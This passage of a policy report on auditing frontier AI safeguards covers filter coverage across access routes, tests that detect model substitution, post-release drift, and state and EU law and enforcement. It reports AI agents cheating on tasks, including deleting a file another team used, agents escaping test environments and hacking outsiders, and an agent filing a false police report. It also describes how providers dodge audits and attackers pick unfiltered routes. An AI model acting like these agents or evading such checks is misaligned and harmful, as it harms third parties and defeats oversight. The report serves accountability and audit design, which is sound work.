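One mistake auditors can make is to examine only the most visible or best-behaved product. A frontier developer may also have preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, research models that only its staff use, and custom weights in a customer's own data centre. Auditors drift towards whatever is easiest to see, usually without meaning to. That is often the public chat app, which the company also has the most reason to protect.

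Configuration drift makes a finding out of date even if the model's weights stay the same. The company might loosen a filter, give the model a new tool, or send some users' requests to a different model at busy times. The auditor may also have tested a test copy that never matched the product customers use.

Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet an agent built on it may carry out the same project in twenty steps that each look harmless. A strong safeguard can hide a weak one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one OpenAI model under several safeguard configurations. With the full production safeguards, the model refused every request in a test about evading biological screening. With the filters disabled, an early version rarely refused. Testing only the finished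 product would have missed this weakness, which would have left any route without the filters almost unprotected against those requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

The last error is to treat strong product security as evidence of strong internal security. A company may protect its API with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. Someone who steals the weights bypasses the API's defences. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen.

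### Coverage and filter quality

If a filter screens a share c of harmful requests and stops a share e of those it screens, the share that gets through is

1 − c × e

| Filter stops | Traffic it screens | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 5.95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% |

Cutting the filter's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would prevent only about a seventh of the failures. Extending the filter from 95% to 99% of traffic, with its miss rate still at 1%, would prevent two-thirds of them. When the uncovered share of traffic and the miss rate are both small, the total failure rate is roughly their sum (here 5% plus 1%), so the company should usually work on the larger one first.

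The formula assumes that harmful requests are spread across the routes in the same way as ordinary traffic, but attackers can choose their route. If they send half of their requests through the unscreened 5%, about 50.5% of all harmful requests get through. If they send all of their requests that way, all of them get through, however good the filter is elsewhere.

Like a failure rate, average coverage is a poor guide to the risk from determined attackers, because they look for the weakest route. To assess that risk, the auditor should report the weakest route and how hard it is to reach. For example, an unfiltered version that only one vetted hospital can use is less dangerous than one open to anybody with a credit card.

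### Listing the routes and sampling from them

An auditor can check coverage in five steps:

1. List every model, product and customer version, including internal tools, and record the model, filters and system prompt each one uses. Compare the company's list with its billing records and use of computing power, because a route missing from the list will probably still appear there.
2. Send a few simple test requests through every route, then choose a sample of routes for longer attacks.
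3. Check that the running model and filters match the tested ones.
4. Keep watching for changes.
5. Withdraw the finding for any route where its conditions no longer hold.

Sampling alone is a poor way to find rare exceptions. If a company runs 400 customer versions and has switched the filter off for eight of them, an auditor who picks 30 at random has a 53% chance of missing all eight. To cut that chance to 5%, the auditor would need to examine about 125.

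No red team could spend 30 days on each of 125 versions, but with suitable accounts, a program could send a few requests that the filter ought to block through all 400 routes. The auditor can then save the experts' time for the routes where a failure would do the most harm, plus a few chosen at random so that the company can't predict them. Some test requests should come from accounts that the company doesn't know belong to the auditor, in case it treats the auditor's traffic differently.

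### Matching the running model to the tested one

An API customer sees only text, and the model producing it may not be the one the service names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. It found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and it tested three of the services closely.

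Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a check of the model's identity, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API, but the resold versions scored about 37%. Harmfulness scores also differed, and some were nearly twice the official figure. A researcher who tests safeguards through a reseller may therefore be testing the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues caution that their identity checks are probabilistic and don't establish that a seller meant to deceive anyone. The results are also weak evidence of how often developers or their official cloud partners run the wrong model, because the study covered only unofficial resellers.

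These identity checks rely on statistical signatures, patterns in a model's output that set it apart from other models. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for providers that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model's weights. After sending 200 prompts to the service, the auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it:

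z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the tokens in the reply. For each token, s is its surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it), H is the average surprise under that model at that point, and σ² is the variance. The claimed model would rarely write a reply that scores above 3.

Honest providers complicate this by running the same model with different settings. A higher temperature, for example, makes a model's choice of words more random, so every reply is somewhat more surprising. The auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, which removes most of this general shift. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3, because a provider that swaps models leaves a few very odd replies among many normal ones. The auditor raises an alarm only if there are more such replies than any of 16 to 19 legitimate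 configurations would usually produce.

The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When a provider replaced the model for 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests detected none of the substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared them. But in one setting the new test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that setting was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. A developer could easily make that substitution by accident, such as by forgetting to update one route.

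If one round of testing has a 69% chance of catching a substitution, three independent rounds have a 97% chance. Repeating the test doesn't help with a blind spot of this kind, because every round will miss the substitution. It does help with false alarms. Weekly tests with a 6.9% false alarm rate would wrongly flag an honest provider three or four times a year, so an auditor should run the test again before acting on an alarm.

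Outsiders can't run this test on closed models because they don't have the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other methods also assume access that outsiders lack, and that checks based only on output are often weak against realistic substitution. An auditor working with the company has better options. The auditor could run the calculation on the company's computers, or record a large set of replies during the audit and compare later replies with them.

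The auditor could also ask for the probabilities the model assigns to its words. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected changes as small as a single step of extra training by requesting one token of output at a time. By their estimate, this costs a thousandth as much as existing methods, so an auditor could afford to check often. Such a sensitive test will also detect many harmless changes, so after an alarm the auditor should examine the safeguards before concluding that they are weaker.

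Agents need a different signature because much of their work is using tools. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in set situations. This method detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs tested. The paper also warns that text-based checks can wrongly flag an honest provider of an agent service.

A provider that expects an audit can try to evade it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research in which providers avoided detection by substituting models at random or by treating benchmark questions differently. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic.

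Even a perfect match would show only that the model is the same. A company can switch off a filter without changing the model, and the signature may not change either. So the auditor has to test the filters separately, by sending requests they should block.

### Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs

The double-blind test of Gemini used hardware attestation to show what software ran inside a sealed test environment. A developer could extend this to the servers that answer customers, so that each server signs a fingerprint of its model, filter and system prompt. The auditor would compare these with the fingerprints of the tested versions.

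Comparing fingerprints would reveal a changed filter immediately, but only on servers that take part. The auditor would still need evidence that no customer's requests go to other machines. Each legitimate update would also produce a new fingerprint, and someone would have to decide whether the old test results still apply. A matching fingerprint would show that the filter is unchanged, but not that it works.

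Logs can show what happened to requests between the auditor's visits. Ordinary logs are weak evidence because the company can edit them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. The company regularly sends the latest code to the auditor, for example every hour, so it can't rebuild the whole chain without the auditor noticing. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late. Hourly codes give the auditor evidence that the company wrote its entries at the time and not just before an inspection.

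The codes can't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it, or that the company logged every request. To check for missing entries, the auditor can send requests from unannounced accounts and look for them in the log later. If the log leaves out a random 5% of traffic, the chance that 60 such requests would all appear is less than 5%. If it leaves out one route, the auditor will notice only by sending requests through that route, which again requires a complete list of routes.

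### Changes after release

Developers often adjust safeguards after release and don't always announce it. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks these changes with 542 biology prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse the hazardous prompts when general users send them, and answer those that are harmless or close to the boundary.

| Model | Measure | Earlier | Later |
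|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% (early October 2026) | About 80% (early November) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permitted prompts answered | 37.3% (29 October 2026) | 56.7% (5 November) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% |

Claude Opus 5.5 became more useful with no obvious loss of protection, since it still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Grok 4.7 refused fewer hazardous prompts but answered only a slightly larger share of the permitted ones. SecureBio traced both changes to how often the API blocked requests, which suggests that the filters around the models had changed. Gemini's refusals also shifted from replies written by the model to blocks by the API. An auditor who checked only that the model was the same could have missed all three changes.

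Grok's SecureBio score fell by about eight points in a month, though most of the other models SecureBio tracks have been steady so far. A yearly audit could be wrong for most of the year after a drop like Grok's. SecureBio's prompts are direct requests, not sustained attacks, so a steady score doesn't show that a safeguard still resists a skilled attacker.

Brundage and colleagues would match how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. They suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. They want continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration. They also propose "live certification", in which each finding lists the conditions it depends on and the auditor flags or downgrades the finding when a condition no longer holds.

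In the biological example, the conditions might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Condition | How to watch it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The list of routes is complete | The company reports new routes before opening them, and the auditor compares the list with billing records every quarter | The company can't use the finding to describe its service as a whole |
| The filter runs on every route | Automated requests through each route every day | The finding lapses for that route at once |
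| The model is the tested version | A signature test every week, repeated after an alarm | The finding lapses until the auditor has tested the new version |
| Refusals stay close to the tested level | A fixed set of private prompts every month | A fall of more than five points triggers a new attack by the red team |

The hardest part is deciding which changes should trigger a new review, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this yet. If every small update, such as a fix for a newly discovered jailbreak, cancelled a finding, companies would either stop improving their filters or stop reporting the improvements. A fair rule would let narrow repairs go ahead under automated checks and require new red-teaming when the company replaces the model, removes a filter or gives the system a new kind of tool. The company and the auditor should agree on the categories in advance, so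 that the company can't call a major change minor after making it.

### Uneven protection between and within companies

Some companies' safeguards are much easier to break than others'. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that includes only defences at least one developer already runs, so developers cannot easily call it impossible to meet.

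Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The comparison distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the API. The source of a refusal may matter to a buyer as much as the total number of refusals. If most of a model's protection comes from the developer's API, a customer who uses the model through a partner's cloud should ask whether that cloud runs the same filters.

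In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its most widely reported result is how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one case, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

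| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences between models from the same company are especially useful to an auditor. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as its best Gemini 4 model, so the Gemini 4 model's good result would have badly misled a customer who used Flash. Small differences in cheating rates are less informative. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

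The cheating score measures how agents behave when a user gives them legitimate work. It doesn't show whether a filter would stop someone who wants help with a biological weapon, or whether that filter runs on every route. Gray Swan measures misuse separately, as the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For biological misuse, that chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Rankings also vary by hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

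Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models lead the cheating table. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though not to reject the results. Repeating them is harder because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.

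Companies also mark AI-generated content unevenly. In the study of voluntary commitments that Bengio and colleagues cite, companies did better on marking such content than on anything else. But *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Both results can be true because the large developers that make public commitments are not typical of businesses that offer image generation. Many of those businesses build on another company's model, and checking that company's own app would not show whether the businesses using its model had kept the marking.

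### Downloadable copies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can put filters only on the copies it hosts itself. *API-TAIL* tested 17 honest endpoints for a single open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, through one online marketplace. Providers choose their own settings and system prompts for such models, usually without documenting them. People also run private copies that no auditor can list, so the inventory in the first step of the procedure can never be complete.

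A private copy of a model has only the protections its developer built in, and these can be very weak. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. A little retraining can remove even strong built-in refusals.

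An auditor who reports on a hosted service should therefore state that the findings don't cover downloaded copies. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the auditor should test them before release, without outside filters, and retrain the model as an attacker would. The auditor mainly needs to establish what the model can do once its refusals are gone, because the developer can't withdraw the weights later. In the biological example, the company promised to repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning, which it could not do for a copy on someone else's computer.

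## What the law requires and what a breach costs

An auditor can report that a company's filter is off on one access route, but the company still decides whether to switch it on. If doing so is expensive, the decision may depend on what happens to companies that ignore such reports.

### When compliance pays

A company that weighs only costs will comply when

C < p × (F + L) + B

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that an authority catches and punishes a breach, F is the penalty, and L covers the other losses that follow, such as legal fees and lost customers. B is the benefit of being seen to comply, such as a contract with a buyer who insists on an audit.

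The chance of punishment depends on four steps:

p = i × d × t × e

Someone has to inspect the safeguard (i), detect the breach (d) and report it truthfully (t), and then an authority has to act on the report and win (e). Each letter stands for the probability of that step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

Suppose a company would have to spend $20 million to run its filters on a partner's cloud, and would lose $50 million in total if an authority punished it for leaving them off. Leaving B aside, the results might look like this:

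| Case | Inspection | Detection | Truthful report | Enforcement | Chance of punishment | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step works fairly well | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 52% | $26 million |
| The auditor usually hides bad news | 90% | 80% | 10% | 80% | 6% | $3 million |
| The same auditor, with every other step perfect | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% | $5 million |

The company installs the filters only in the first case. If the auditor usually hides bad news, even perfect inspectors and prosecutors can't raise the chance of punishment above 10%. A government should therefore find the weakest step before spending more on the others.

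Compliance can also mean delaying a launch, which may cost far more than the safeguard. According to its securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 5%, each week of delay would cost about $65 million in revenue.

Many people at these companies would obey the law even if breaking it were cheaper. The formula is most useful for predicting what happens when commercial pressure is strong and the people who object to breaking the law are overruled.

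### Duties in three states and the European Union

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its code of practice gives them one way to show compliance.

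| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, as a rule |
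| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Published with a new model | Summary of risk tests and outside evaluators' role | The same | The same, in machine-readable form | Under the code, a report to the AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
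| Outside check | The framework must describe any use of third parties | The same | Yearly compliance audit | Independent evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

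All three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the main penalty clauses cover only large developers.

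*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they claim. The law provides more for the companies' role than for the public checks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives no agency a right to inspect a model or a company's records, so the state has to rely on company reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's general powers to investigate.

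New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reports that it would have required third-party audits and banned the release of models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that it would also have let the Attorney General read the unredacted safety protocol. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

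New York kept the power to write further rules, which will sit with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office may consider requiring more information after incidents or having developers send it their frameworks. This power could become important because the office could tighten reporting without another law, though it can't raise the fines.

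The EU has also faced pressure to loosen its rules. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would mainly have delayed rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and would not have lowered the fines for general-purpose models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### A hack that might not count as an incident

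The states' reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

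The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests a loss near $1 billion. It could still qualify under the remaining definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each of those points.

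This weakens detection, because small failures reveal weak safeguards before anyone dies. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason. A better definition would include any case in which an AI agent breaks into an outsider's system without permission, whatever the damage.

### What the Illinois audit covers

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

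The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably meet this test by bringing in specialists. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because accountants often lack AI expertise and AI researchers often lack audit experience. It advises developers to start looking for auditors now.

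Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire another firm the following year. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, or require a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free computing credits like those METR accepts would disqualify an auditor.

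The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the company published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to leave a record that a second team could check. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" if the two sides disagree.

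The report must contain:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
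- the methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature

The audit checks only compliance, so a company can pass by promising little. The audit also doesn't have to cover the separate duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hired its first auditor late in 2028 might publish nothing until 2029.

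The state has no explicit right to the unredacted report. When officials ask for access, the company can give them a version with the same permitted redactions. But the Act exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. A company might hand it over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might seek it through a subpoena or a lawsuit. The unredacted report should still exist, because the company must keep it for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

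This gap matters most when the auditor has found something serious. A company could cut a passage about a broken filter by describing it as a cybersecurity risk, perhaps correctly, and the officials who decide whether to sue wouldn't see it. They would know the company had cut something but might struggle to judge whether the cut was worth challenging in court.

An unfavorable audit also carries no automatic penalty. The Attorney General would have to sue the company, for instance for breaking its own framework. Failing to have an audit is itself a violation, but the maximum fine for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit costs.

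### Fines compared with revenue

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $128,000 a minute. The maximum fines compare with that revenue as follows:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | About 23 minutes |
| EU fine of 3% of yearly turnover | About $2 billion | About 11 days |

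The EU figure is based on the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four, but the legal maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, which can be much lower for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. At that rate for a full year, the maximum EU fine would be about $168 million, still 56 times the highest state fine for a single violation.

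These are maximums, and courts may impose much less. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and it also takes into account commitments the company made under the code. But if a company broke its framework on five releases and Illinois proved each as a separate violation, the penalties could total $13 million, which Anthropic would earn in an hour and 41 minutes.

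With a 52% chance of punishment, a $1 million fine alone gives a company reason to spend up to about $520,000 on compliance. That would pay for writing a framework or filing incident reports, but not for the $20 million filters in the example. A $2 billion EU fine would justify those filters even if the chance of punishment were only 1%.

The EU also has better tools for detecting breaches. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information, so a company can't avoid the larger penalty just by keeping the regulator out. But the Commission has only had the power to impose these fines since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how willing it is to use them.

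### Alleged breaches and enforcement so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Fortune (2026), the group thinks OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

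Vague promises make such breaches hard to prove. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

The Hugging Face break-in prompted a stronger response. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was also reportedly likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

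On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its precautions, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped. None of this has yet been proved in court.

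California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If so, the investigation has already revealed more than voluntary disclosure did. But the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). An auditor already inside the company, with a right to see its incident logs, might have obtained the full list sooner.

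The state is seeking court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The total fine would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as violations, $3.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, and theoretically $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. This uncertainty gives OpenAI more reason to settle than the $2,500 figure suggests.

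Private groups are also suing, although none of the three state laws creates a private right to sue over breaches. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups want a court order and cite incidents including one in which an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally must show they lost money or property, so the companies may try to have the case dismissed before a court examines their safeguards.

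Another case could weaken the disclosure laws. SpaceX's AI business is challenging a different California statute, which requires summaries of training data, arguing that it violates the First Amendment right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine similar laws elsewhere. If courts stopped states from compelling safety disclosures, states could no longer fine companies for failing to make them.

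States also need money to hire people who understand the evidence. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should make oversight less dependent on yearly budget decisions. California's SB 53 has no such charge.

### How whistleblowers raise the chance of detection

An auditor visits for a limited time and sees what the company provides, whereas employees may know about a missing filter for months. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of finding a deliberately hidden breach that five employees know about. If each employee has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that the audit or an employee reveals the breach is 77%. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance of reporting it to 2%, the chance that the breach is revealed falls to 37%.

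In this example, protecting staff could more than double detection at very little public cost, though the exact figures are unreliable because real employees influence each other. Protection also makes auditors less likely to leave out a serious finding, since an employee might later tell the Attorney General.

California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can order a company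 to stop retaliating while a case continues, and award legal fees to employees who win.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers receive the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. This would make it harder for them to claim they hadn't known about a problem.

Illinois has copied much of this system and also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. Connecticut adopted protections for frontier-model whistleblowers in May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law.

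The special protections leave out some people, such as an engineer who works on billing and discovers an unfiltered route but has no responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law could still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but the engineer might need a lawyer to find out. Contractors may be less sure of protection, because the special protection refers to employees.

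Illinois also doesn't list the outside auditor among the people an employee can safely report to under the Act. The auditor may be the first outsider an employee meets, and Homewood and colleagues recommend that compliance reviews include private staff interviews. An employee who answers an auditor honestly should have the same protection as one who calls the Attorney General.

Financial rewards could encourage more reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under the state AI laws, a similar share of a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000. An employee might have far more than that in company shares, so a large enough reward would probably have to come from a separate fund or a larger penalty.

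### Can small fines change behaviour?

Defenders of the state laws can reasonably argue that the fine is the smallest part of the punishment. A lawsuit can reveal internal documents, occupy executives for years and alarm customers, all of which count toward L in the formula. Once someone has inspected the safeguard, found the breach and reported it, bad publicity may also lose the company business, even if no court or other authority acts against it.

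Court orders can be more powerful than fines because a company can't just pay and continue. In the California case, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test environments or monitor its agents, with further penalties if it disobeys. The penalty clauses of the three frontier AI laws provide only for fines, so a state that wants an order has to rely on other laws, as California has done with its unfair competition and nuisance laws.

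The ban on false statements can also work with a small fine. Under the ban, a company's public claim about its filters could be used against it in court, so its lawyers may insist on checking the claim before publication. This could make companies' claims more accurate at little cost, but it could also make them vaguer, since the easiest way to avoid a false statement is to say less.

The opposing case is that publicity is unreliable. OpenAI faced a public accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and by July its safeguards had failed much more seriously. The accusation may have had some effect, but it clearly didn't prevent the later failure. Reputation also matters less when every major developer has similar trouble. A customer who is unhappy with OpenAI may find that the same nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI too.

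Lawsuits are also slow compared with AI development. California sued four months after the break-in, and OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 in the meantime. A final judgment could take years, and by then an order written for one test environment may be out of date. A court can issue a temporary order sooner, but the state first has to persuade a judge with the evidence it has obtained so far.

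The size of the fine also affects how seriously a company's managers treat a legal duty. A safety team that wants to delay a launch can point to a possible EU fine of hundreds of millions of dollars, which the finance department has to take into account. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the team has to argue from the possibility of lawsuits and bad publicity. Similarly, the plants in Gujarat most likely to face serious penalties cut pollution the most.

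Small fines are therefore probably enough to make companies publish frameworks and file reports, since these duties are cheap and anyone can see when a company neglects them. They are too small to make a reluctant company delay a profitable model or run an expensive filter on every route. To enforce those duties, the states would need fines tied to turnover, as in the EU, or an explicit power to ask a court to restrict the model. Illinois could also improve its law before the first audits in 2028 by giving the Attorney General the unredacted report and protecting employees who speak to the auditor.

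## Insurance, liability, buyers and competitors

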